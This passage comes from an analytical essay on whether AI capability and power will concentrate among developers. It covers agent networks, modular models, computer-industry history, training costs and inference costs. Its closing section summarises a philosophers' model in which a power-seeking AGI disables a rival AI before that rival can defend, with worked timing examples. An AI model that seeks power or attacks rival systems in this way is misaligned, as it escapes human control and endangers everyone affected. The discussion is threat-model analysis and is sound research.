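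Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so customers will turn to cheaper specialists that are good enough. These specialists must be able to find one another and communicate. Two standards already help. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can make it safe.

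Such a network might have no single owner for a regulator to hold responsible. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that checking that each agent is safe doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Tomašev and colleagues proposed linking every agent to a legally identified owner and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also suggested taxing excessive accumulation of computing power, so they evidently didn't assume a network would stay decentralised by itself.

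Coordination has a price, which *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) expresses as

C = |y₁| + |y₂| + … + |y_T| + T × c

Here T is the number of rounds, |y₁| is the length of the first round's message, |y₂| is the length of the second's, and so on, and c is the overhead of keeping the agents synchronized for one round. If agents exchange one 500-token message per round for ten rounds, and the overhead is equivalent to 100 tokens a round, coordination takes the equivalent of 6,000 tokens. The paper defines an agent as a description of a role together with instructions for how to behave, so ten agents may be a single company's model running under ten sets of instructions.

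Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, programming and planning in a game. Each team had the same tools and total compute as the single agent.

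A team of agents with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning, where each step depends on earlier ones. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained less than 40% of the variation in performance.

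If the pattern holds as models improve, teams will lose their advantage on more tasks, and the owner of the best single model will gain. Teams may still help as harder tasks appear, but even then they may need a coordinator. Mistakes multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, compared with about fourfold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. Web browsing was an exception: agents that communicated directly with one another did 9% better than a single agent. Whoever supplies the coordinator could decide which specialists get work, much as search engine companies decide which websites get visitors.

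### A model with several owners

The agents in these networks are complete models or programs that exchange messages. A single neural network can also be modular, with different organisations building its parts. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets organisations, such as hospitals with confidential records, improve a shared model without handing over their data.

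FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of its many modules, called experts. In an ordinary mixture of experts, one developer trains all the modules together on all the data, and no outsider can build or replace one. Shi and colleagues wanted separate owners to be able to train modules that would still work together.

They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then takes a copy of this model and duplicates some of its layers to make a new module. The owner keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only the new module on private data. Because every module is trained alongside the same fixed model, each learns to work with that model and therefore, indirectly, with the other modules. This stage uses 50 billion tokens per owner, a twentieth of the number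 used to train the public model.

The owner also trains a short list of numbers, r, which describes the kind of text its module is good at. When all the owners have finished, they combine their modules and put these lists together to make the router. For a token that the network represents as x, module i gets the score

rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The first term measures how well the token matches the module's speciality. The second is a negative adjustment, needed because each module was trained with only the public model as an alternative, and the router would otherwise choose it too often. The network runs the highest-scoring modules and adds their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. The owners can then fine-tune the router on public text that resembles their private data.

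Shi and colleagues compared several approaches using a public data set and three others, covering mathematics, programming and educational text.

| Approach | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Averaging the weights of separately trained models | 39.6 |
| Best earlier method of combining models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on half of all the data, with the same compute | 46.3 |
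| One model trained on all the data, with twice the compute | 51.5 |

The data owners in FlexOlmo therefore got most of the benefit of pooling their data without pooling it. In mathematics, the score rose from 8 to 51. A stripped-down version whose modules were not trained alongside the frozen public model scored only 38.8. These results support both sides of the 2008 debate. Separately trained parts can share what they have learned, as Hanson expected, but they do so much better when their makers plan for it, which was Yudkowsky's exception.

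A data owner can also withdraw their module. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module from a larger, eight-module version of the model, it got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. This could give data owners some bargaining power, since they could threaten to withdraw if they disliked how others used the model. But, as with released weights, they can't recall copies that others already have.

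The method has other drawbacks. The eight-module version uses about 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model, so it is more expensive to run. Some private data can also leak. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract mathematics documents, they recovered 0.7% of them from the combined model and 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data alone. The researchers trained every module themselves, using data sets that stood in for private ones. Nobody has shown that rival organisations would cooperate in this way, or that the method works for models hundreds of times larger.

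Every module also depends on the same public model, so if the group moves to a better one, each owner has to retrain its module. Anyone can download FlexOlmo's public model, but a company that owned the shared model in a similar system could charge for access, change the model or favour its own modules. In the computer industry, owning such a part has given companies a lot of power.

### From IBM to Microsoft and Intel

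Before the 1960s, customers who moved to a new computer often had to rewrite their programs and replace their printers and tape drives. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs and use the same equipment. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explain in *Design Rules* (2000) that IBM did this by setting rules for how the parts would connect before its engineers designed them. Each team could then change its part without consulting the others, as long as it followed the rules. Outsiders could follow the rules too, and new firms, some founded by former IBM engineers, began selling disk drives and other equipment that plugged into IBM's machines.

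Baldwin and Clark also showed mathematically why modularity rewards experiments. Suppose a new design may be better or worse than the old one, and the difference in value follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Users keep the old design if the new one is worse, so the expected gain is about 0.4σ. Now divide the system into j independent modules, each with a standard deviation of σ/√j, so that the total uncertainty stays the same. Users can accept the good modules and reject the bad ones, and the expected gain becomes

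j × 0.4 × σ/√j = 0.4σ√j

Splitting a design into four modules doubles the expected gain, and splitting it into 25 multiplies the gain by five. The gain is larger if several firms attempt each module and users pick the best version. But someone has to pay to design the interfaces and test whether the parts work together.

Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, contrasted modular systems with the factories that produced the giant corporations of the late nineteenth century. When a product passes through a series of steps, the slowest step limits the factory's output. If three steps can handle 100, 80 and 120 units an hour, the factory makes 80, and speeding up the first step doesn't change that. Someone has to watch the entire process and keep moving resources to the bottleneck, which favours a single firm with central management. The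 results of Kim and colleagues suggest a similar division in AI, since their teams did well on a task that split into parts and badly on one that required a sequence of dependent steps.

Modularity took a long time to change the computer industry. In 1980, sixteen years after IBM announced the modular System/360, the industry was still dominated by integrated firms such as IBM, which made their own chips, machines and software. By 2000 these firms had almost disappeared, according to Baldwin. Firms that each specialised in one layer, such as chips, operating systems or applications, had replaced them. Andy Grove, who ran Intel during much of this change, thought ever cheaper chips had helped cause it. Someone who predicted in 1964, based on the System/360's design, that power would soon spread would have been wrong.

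IBM developed its PC, released in 1981, in a hurry and built it mostly from parts that anyone could buy. According to InformIT, this made most of the hardware impossible to patent. Intel supplied the main chips, and IBM's contract left Microsoft in control of the operating system. IBM also published the circuit diagrams and the source code of the PC's built-in software in a reference manual. In *Why do we all use Wintel machines these days?*, a Microsoft engineer credits this manual with the PC's success. Copyright still protected this software, but competitors such as Compaq wrote their own versions that did the same job.

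Many firms could now make PCs, and competition pushed prices down. But almost all the machines needed Microsoft's operating system and a processor compatible with Intel's. *The Global Political Economy of Wintelism* describes the two companies' standards as rules that every new entrant had to accept. In 1999 a US court found that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs every year for a decade.

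Microsoft's and Intel's parts were harder to replace than the others, though no more essential, since a PC without a disk drive or a screen was also of little use. A PC maker could switch to another brand of disk drive without its customers noticing, but a different operating system would not run their programs. Software companies wrote for the system with the most users, and the added software attracted more users to it. Hanson's list includes this network effect.

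IBM had been more careful with the processor than with the operating system. It insisted on a second supplier, so Intel let AMD make the same chips. Intel later refused to share the design of its 386 processor, released in 1985, and was its only supplier for several years. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new line of PCs that used a proprietary way of connecting components, but most of the industry kept to the older standard.

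Whether modularity spread power in this case depends on how we measure power. Far more firms began making computers and software, and customers had more choice and lower prices. But control over the standards that all these firms needed passed from IBM to two other companies. For a forecaster, the difficulty of replacing each part would have been a better guide than the number of parts.

Open protocols make it easier to replace one AI model with another, and many customers can already switch without rewriting much of their software. Switching may become harder if an agent builds up years of records about its user, or if other companies' agents work properly only with a particular coordinator. An analyst could measure how hard switching is by recording how long businesses take to change suppliers and how much performance they lose.

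### Do organisations follow the design?

The argument that modular products lead to many independent firms assumes that an industry's structure follows the structure of its products. Researchers call this the mirroring hypothesis. People working on parts that depend on one another have to communicate often, which is easier inside one firm. A fixed interface between parts removes most of that need, so different firms can make them.

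*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 empirical studies of industries, individual firms and open collaborative projects, and concluded that mirroring is common among industries and firms but not universal. A 2010 version of the review covered 102 studies and found support for the hypothesis in about two-thirds of them. That proportion doesn't give the odds that a particular industry will break up, because the studies are not a random sample and they measure mirroring in different ways.

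Firms can depart from the pattern in either direction. A single company may make all the modules itself, as IBM did at first with the System/360, and separate companies may develop closely connected parts together under long-term contracts. The pattern is weakest in open collaborative projects, most of which produce software. Volunteers who have never met can work on tightly connected code because they can all see it and test their changes immediately. Open-weight AI might likewise support many contributors even if it is not very modular, but only if those contributors have the hardware to run and modify it.

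Organisations can also shape the design. A company that controls every layer can choose interfaces that suit its own products, or make its agents work better with its own models than with anyone else's. If most AI systems were tightly integrated, that might be because integration works better, or because a few powerful developers preferred it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare integrated and modular systems built with similar resources, as Kim and colleagues did for teams of agents and Shi and colleagues did for a small model.

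## Does the cost of training keep power in few hands?

Microsoft and Intel gained power because they owned parts that nobody could easily replace. An AI developer may gain power by being one of the few that can afford to train a frontier model. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so the developer with the most users can have the lowest training cost per user. If training costs enough, this could create the kind of natural monopoly that Dai feared.

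Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer that has paid to train a model can enter each new market for little more than the cost of adapting it, because the same model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in software. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to each use is a smaller fixed cost, and the cost each time somebody uses it is low.

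How many developers can survive depends on what customers pay. Let M be the total that they pay each year above the cost of running the models, and let F be what each developer must spend on training to stay at the frontier. If k developers share the customers equally, each receives M/k, which covers F only if

k ≤ M/F

If M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, the market can support six developers. If F triples and M doesn't change, it can support two, but if both triple, it can still support six. Rising training costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if they rise faster than M.

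Korinek and Vipra also found that the market had become less concentrated. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which suggested that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

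Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Customers benefit, but M is then close to zero and nobody recovers the cost of training. Investors can cover the losses for a while. If they stop, some developers will have to leave the market or merge, so fierce competition can still leave only a few suppliers.

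### What a frontier model costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff the biggest expenses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year, because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year.

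Estimates of the current cost vary widely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. By that measure, the cost has roughly doubled each year since 2023, a much slower rise than Epoch AI's trend. Developers now publish little about their newest models, so the database may lack some of the most expensive runs. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment company Cisco, gave a much higher figure, $3 billion to $5 billion per model, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

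These figures may not measure the same thing. Korinek and Vipra note that most estimates cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it. A developer's total spending is far larger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. A newcomer with a few hundred million dollars might be able to pay for one large training run, but not for the experiments needed to design it or for the next model a few months later.

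So far, customers' payments have grown along with these costs. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the same quarter, though growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had made a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One leader can therefore roughly cover its costs, including training. But Anthropic has also committed to $895 billion of future spending on compute, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Few newcomers could persuade suppliers and lenders to accept a commitment of that size.

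Spending can't grow at this pace for long. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it grew 3.5-fold annually, it would exceed the world economy's current annual output of about $100 trillion in less than four years. Once growth slows, developers with smaller budgets may have a chance to catch up. One group of researchers has argued that they will catch up even if the leaders' spending keeps growing.

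### Why the gap might close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets, which they called "meek", will eventually perform almost as well as the best. They compared a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer whose budget never changes. Their measure was loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers have found that when a developer uses its training compute C efficiently, the loss is approximately

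L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues set A to 1,070, α to 0.155 and L₀ to 1.7. Because α is small, each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last. To halve the gap between a model's loss and L₀, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute.

Both developers benefit from progress that they don't pay for. In the model, better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as much compute each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of a = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows by b = 3.92 × 3.57 = 14. If both start with C₀, the gap between their losses after t years is

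G(t) = A × C₀^(−α) × (a^(−αt) − b^(−αt))

The floor L₀ has cancelled out. The gap starts at zero and returns towards zero as t grows, because both terms in the brackets shrink. It is widest when its rate of change is zero, which happens when

ln(a) × a^(−αt) = ln(b) × b^(−αt)

Solving for t gives

t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × ln(b/a)) = ln(2.64 / 1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years

This result doesn't depend on A or C₀, so the gap is widest after 3.3 years whatever the starting budget. The table shows the gap when both developers start with $1,000.

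| Years | Leader's spending | Fixed-budget developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

At first, the leader's extra spending reduces its loss quickly. Later, its loss is so close to the floor that more money can hardly reduce it, while shared progress keeps lowering the other developer's loss towards the same floor. This can't be a forecast, because in the last row a single training run would cost more than the world produces in a year. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changed little if the leader's spending slowed or stopped growing after five years.

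The date of the peak depends more on α than on the other figures. With an older estimate of 0.057 for α, the formula puts the peak at about nine years (the paper gives roughly ten). With Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for chips and spending, the peak comes after 3.2 years. For a developer whose budget matched the frontier when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the gap in loss would therefore have been widest around the middle of 2026.

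Most people want to use a model rather than train one, and Gundlach and colleagues expected convergence to be much faster for them. They assumed that the size of model a person can run for a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. Efficient training requires compute proportional to the square of a model's size, so a model nine times larger takes 81 times as much training compute. Algorithmic progress raises the yearly growth to about 227-fold, compared with 14-fold for the leader, so the customer soon catches up with the best model and can go no further. But this calculation assumes that somebody has trained such a model and is willing to sell or release it, so the customer still depends on a supplier.

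The evidence fits the prediction for users better than the one for developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, narrowed quickly. Testing the prediction for developers requires knowing how much compute went into training each model. They used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, but developers often train small models for unusually long or distil them from larger ones, and the sizes of closed models are secret. The results were inconclusive. The gap between small models and the best appeared to be constant or growing, and it was largest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the theory predicted.

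### Does a small difference in loss matter?

Loss measures prediction, which people don't buy for its own sake, so Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, an older version of the same test. The leader's advantage in scores starts small, widens and then closes. It lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, because small differences in accuracy compound.

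They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. By this formula, the observer would need 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and about 220, less than a page of text, after twenty. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone would pay more for the better model.

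Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that their argument may fail for models that learn from their own attempts or from data generated by other models, because these models do more than imitate a fixed body of human text. A model that learns arithmetic may hardly reduce its loss, because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic. A tiny advantage can also decide who wins a contest.

The same three researchers and two colleagues took up these doubts a year later. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked which measures of performance lead to convergence. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective training compute, and assume that it is smooth and that more compute never makes it worse. The gap closes on this measure if, for any starting compute C₀ and any growth rates b > a > 1,

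P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

They proved that this always happens if P is bounded, meaning that performance can't exceed some maximum. A test score, for instance, can't exceed 100%. The leader gets near the maximum first, but the other developer keeps approaching it too.

If P has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

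P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This second theorem also requires that P's rate of change with respect to log log C eventually only rise or only fall. Trying different measures shows where this condition comes from.

| Performance P(C) | Gap between the two developers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 − C^(−α) (bounded) | Shrinks to zero |
| √(log log C) | Shrinks to zero |
| log log C | Approaches a constant, log(log b / log a) |
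| log C | Grows by log(b/a) every year |
| C^α | Grows exponentially |

The function log log C grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 4.1 when C is 10²⁶, and squaring C to 10⁵² adds only 0.7. A useful ability that grew even more slowly, yet without limit, would hardly be worth training for. So in practice, the gap usually closes when performance has a maximum and persists when it doesn't. A third theorem shows that exactly the same measures converge if the two developers' compute grows as different powers of time, t^a and t^b, rather than exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

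### One skill, two answers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrated the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the AI has an acceptable chance of completing.

Suppose a task has n steps and the AI fails each one independently with probability ε. It finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can finish with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. The error rates in the following table are invented.

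| | Leader's error rate per step | Follower's error rate per step | Success on 10-step tasks | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 2% | 90% against 82% | 69 steps against 34 |
| Late | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% against 99% | 6,931 steps against 693 |

Both engineers are comparing the same two models on the same skill. For the first, the gap has shrunk from about nine percentage points to one, and the cheaper model is probably good enough, but for the second it has grown from 35 steps to more than 6,000.

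Fogelson and colleagues made a similar comparison using METR's data on the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that models complete with a 50% success rate. They assumed that the leader's task length keeps doubling every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget starts level with GPT-4 and follows the same path at 55% of the speed. By their formulas, the gap between the two developers' success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to 13 by the start of 2030. Over the same period, the gap in task length grows from about 5 hours to about 310. They described these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

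Under the same assumptions, if the fixed-budget developer needs 1.8 years to repeat each year of the leader's progress, it falls more than five months further behind every year. Power would appear to be concentrating if measured by the number of firms within six months of the leader, but spreading if measured by test scores.

The right measure depends on the kind of power. Some abilities matter mainly once they pass a threshold. A model that can reliably guide someone through a phishing campaign is dangerous even if a better one exists, and a cheap model will eventually be able to do the same. Fogelson and colleagues contrasted this with the number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to an active defender, which may have no upper limit. Restricting a rival's access to chips would only delay the rival in the first case, but could keep it behind indefinitely in the second.

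In chess, the value of more computing power depends on the opponent. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a player who only wants to defeat people gains nothing from a supercomputer, but one facing another chess program may still gain a great deal. Military and commercial power often resemble play against another program, because they depend on strength relative to a rival's. A government contract, for example, may go entirely to the developer with the best model, however small its advantage. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems don't cover such prizes, because who wins depends on several developers' performance at once.

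The argument also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. If leaders keep their discoveries secret, followers improve more slowly. On measures with a maximum score, the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared, but that could happen long after a leader has used its advantage.

### Cheaper compute helps the leaders too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As hardware and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the same money (the performance effect). The performance effect also benefits the developers who spend most, so they are likely to discover new abilities first and may stay ahead even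 as older abilities spread.

Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, if effective compute per dollar grows 3.92-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current training run in roughly 1.7 years, and one with a thousandth of it in about five. The access effect is therefore large for anyone who can wait that long.

Actual followers have done much better than this. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, even though leading Chinese developers have much less money. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some followers may spend more on training than their revenue suggests, and they can also distil the leaders' models and copy their methods. Estimates of how far a firm will fall behind must therefore account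 for copying as well as cost. If leaders became much better at preventing copying, the cost of training would become a more serious barrier.

Pilz and colleagues argued that the largest developers will usually encounter a dangerous ability before anyone else, which gives governments and others some time to prepare defences before it becomes widely available. Gundlach and colleagues called this period a "governance window", but warned that it also lets a small group accumulate power. Even a temporary advantage can keep power in few hands if its holder can use it to stop others from catching up.

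### When running the model is expensive

The argument from fixed costs assumes that each use of a model is cheap, which has become less true since models began to reason at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that if developers improved performance mainly by using more compute for each answer, the AI business would be less like selling software, where an extra customer costs almost nothing.

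In the earlier example of a natural monopoly, each of 100 customers cost 1 to serve, and a second supplier raised the average cost by half, from 2 to 3. If each customer cost 9 to serve, a second supplier would raise the average by a tenth, from 10 to 11. Heavier use of inference therefore weakens the case for a natural monopoly, because it raises the cost of serving each customer.

Access could also become less equal among users if better answers require thousands of dollars of compute, which only rich people, large firms and governments can afford. When answers are cheap, a student with a subscription may use the same model as a billionaire. Ord expected that the first systems to match human workers might be very expensive to run, so few copies could work at once. Releasing or stealing a model's weights would then spread less power, because most people couldn't afford enough compute to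 use the model at its best.

This disadvantage may not last long for any particular ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and estimated a 13-fold annual fall since 2023.

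Part of the fall in cost comes from models writing less to get the same result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to solve the same share, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

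Epoch AI also gave the example of an AI that can build a web interface for a complex economic model, initially at a cost of $50,000. If the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, the same work would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. At that rate, someone with a thousandth of a rich user's budget would have to wait between three and just over four years for the same result. That wait would matter much more to a firm whose competitor already has the result than to a student.

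Customers who don't need the best model can wait less or not at all. Martindale (2026) reported in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-priced models deliver 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. Fogelson and colleagues' first engineer would probably accept that trade-off, but their second might not.

Fogelson and colleagues, citing later work by Ord, noted that extra inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure of task length. A rich user who spends a hundred times as much on one problem may therefore get only a slightly better answer. But the same user could instead spend the money on a hundred problems at once, an advantage that has no obvious maximum and belongs to whoever can afford the most chips. Fogelson and colleagues left open how much income this would bring, since that depends on how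 many more tasks are worth doing.

### Training on scattered computers

Small developers might overcome the cost of training by sharing it. In the example based on Epoch AI's equation, ten owners who pooled their training compute could match the output of a single large owner. Pooling is hard because in ordinary training, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, which requires far faster connections than the internet provides.

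Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced this problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each group of computers trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests with eight groups, DiLoCo worked about as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. The following year, the US company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers supplied by about 30 contributors across three continents.

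Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered computers, because each one can generate a model's practice attempts on its own and send back only the results. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs, but that their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year. If this continued while frontier training grew fivefold a year, internet runs would catch up in about five years. That is unlikely, since it is much easier to multiply a small project by 20 than a large one. Organisers would have to find contributors with millions of advanced chips, most of which already belong to large companies, and persuade them to give up more profitable uses.

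Large developers can use the same methods. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres, and a company that can link distant sites no longer needs to find enough electricity for a huge training run in one place. Its private connections are also much faster than a volunteer's. Training across many sites therefore spreads power only if the sites have different owners who all receive the finished weights. A company that only rented the owners' computers could keep the model for itself.

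## When does a lead turn into lasting control?

A developer can be well ahead of its rivals without controlling them. It might lose its lead within months, or use that time to disable its rivals and stay ahead permanently. On one view, the outcome depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they can defend themselves before the leader attacks. Copyability, legibility, modularity and training cost would then matter only by changing how long rivals take to catch up and prepare defences, and how long the leader takes to attack.

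### Lag, attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, turned this idea into a simple model. They shared it as a draft to get comments, and no later version seems to have appeared. They imagine two AGIs that seek power and can improve themselves, where the first wants to disable the second before it can resist. The model has four times:

- L, the lag between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
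- T, the takeoff time, which an AI needs to start acting on its own and become able to plan an attack or a defence.
- A, the time it takes to prepare and carry out an attack after takeoff.
- D, the time it takes to prepare a defence after takeoff.

The first AI can attack at time T + A, and the second has its defence ready at L + T + D. One power prevails if

T + A < L + T + D, or A < L + D

Takeoff time doesn't affect the condition because it delays both AIs equally. The condition also favours the leader, since the lag can make a follower too late even if it prepares its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack.

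This result rests on strong assumptions. There are only two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The first always attacks and the second always defends, each as soon as it can and without knowing what the other has decided. An attack succeeds if and only if the target hasn't finished its defence. The two AIs can't bargain, and they meet only once.

Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled each one as a bell curve and calculated the chance that A is less than L + D. Their two cases are below, with the average times in days.

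| Lag | Attack | Defence | Average of L + D − A | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | About 0.3% |

In the second case, L + D − A has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the leader wins only if L + D − A is at least nearly three standard deviations above its average.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought cybersecurity research gave a reasonable case for expecting attacks to be quicker than defences. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. Defence may have the advantage when both sides invest heavily, because the defender could then find nearly all the flaws, as it must to be safe. AI could make such investment much cheaper, so the balance between attack and defence is uncertain.

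### How copying changes the outcome

Suppose an attack takes 60 days, a defence takes 30, and the follower is 120 days behind. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day 60 and the follower's defence is not ready until day 150, so the leader prevails. If someone leaks the leader's model and this cuts the lag to 10 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 40 and both powers survive.

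The leak changes the outcome only if it cuts the follower's lag below 30 days, which is how much longer an attack takes than a defence. If it cut the lag from 120 days to 40, the follower would be much closer but still lose. If a defence took longer than an attack, even a follower with no lag would lose. Copying by a rival therefore doesn't always spread power. The leader would also know the leaked model's weaknesses, which might let the leader attack faster.

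Owner copying has a different effect, because more copies can speed up both attack and defence without changing the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made the same point in reverse, using a shortage of resources. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins, because the follower is ready at 101. If a shortage makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower is ready in time, at 126. In the example of the leaked model, if both sides had enough copies to work four times as fast, the attack would take 15 days and the defence 7.5. With its 10-day lag, the follower would be ready after 17.5 days, which would now be too late.

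The other properties also affect these times. High training costs may lengthen the lag by leaving fewer close followers. A modular system may be quicker to defend if its owner can replace a compromised part, but an attack on a part that everyone uses could disable all the leader's rivals at once. Legibility may help an attacker find flaws in a model or help its owner fix them first.

If the follower can shorten its own takeoff by copying, the length of the leader's takeoff affects whether the follower is ready in time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to produce many powers, partly because developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. Suppose the leader attacks 60 days after completing its takeoff, and the follower starts 120 days late, completes its takeoff in half the time, and then needs 30 days to get ready. If the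 leader's takeoff lasts 200 days, it attacks on day 260, and the follower is ready on day 250. If the leader's takeoff lasts 20 days, it attacks on day 80, and the follower isn't ready until day 160.

### Would the leader attack?

A leader that could win might still prefer peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's fuller model has the leader attack only if it expects to do better by attacking:

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

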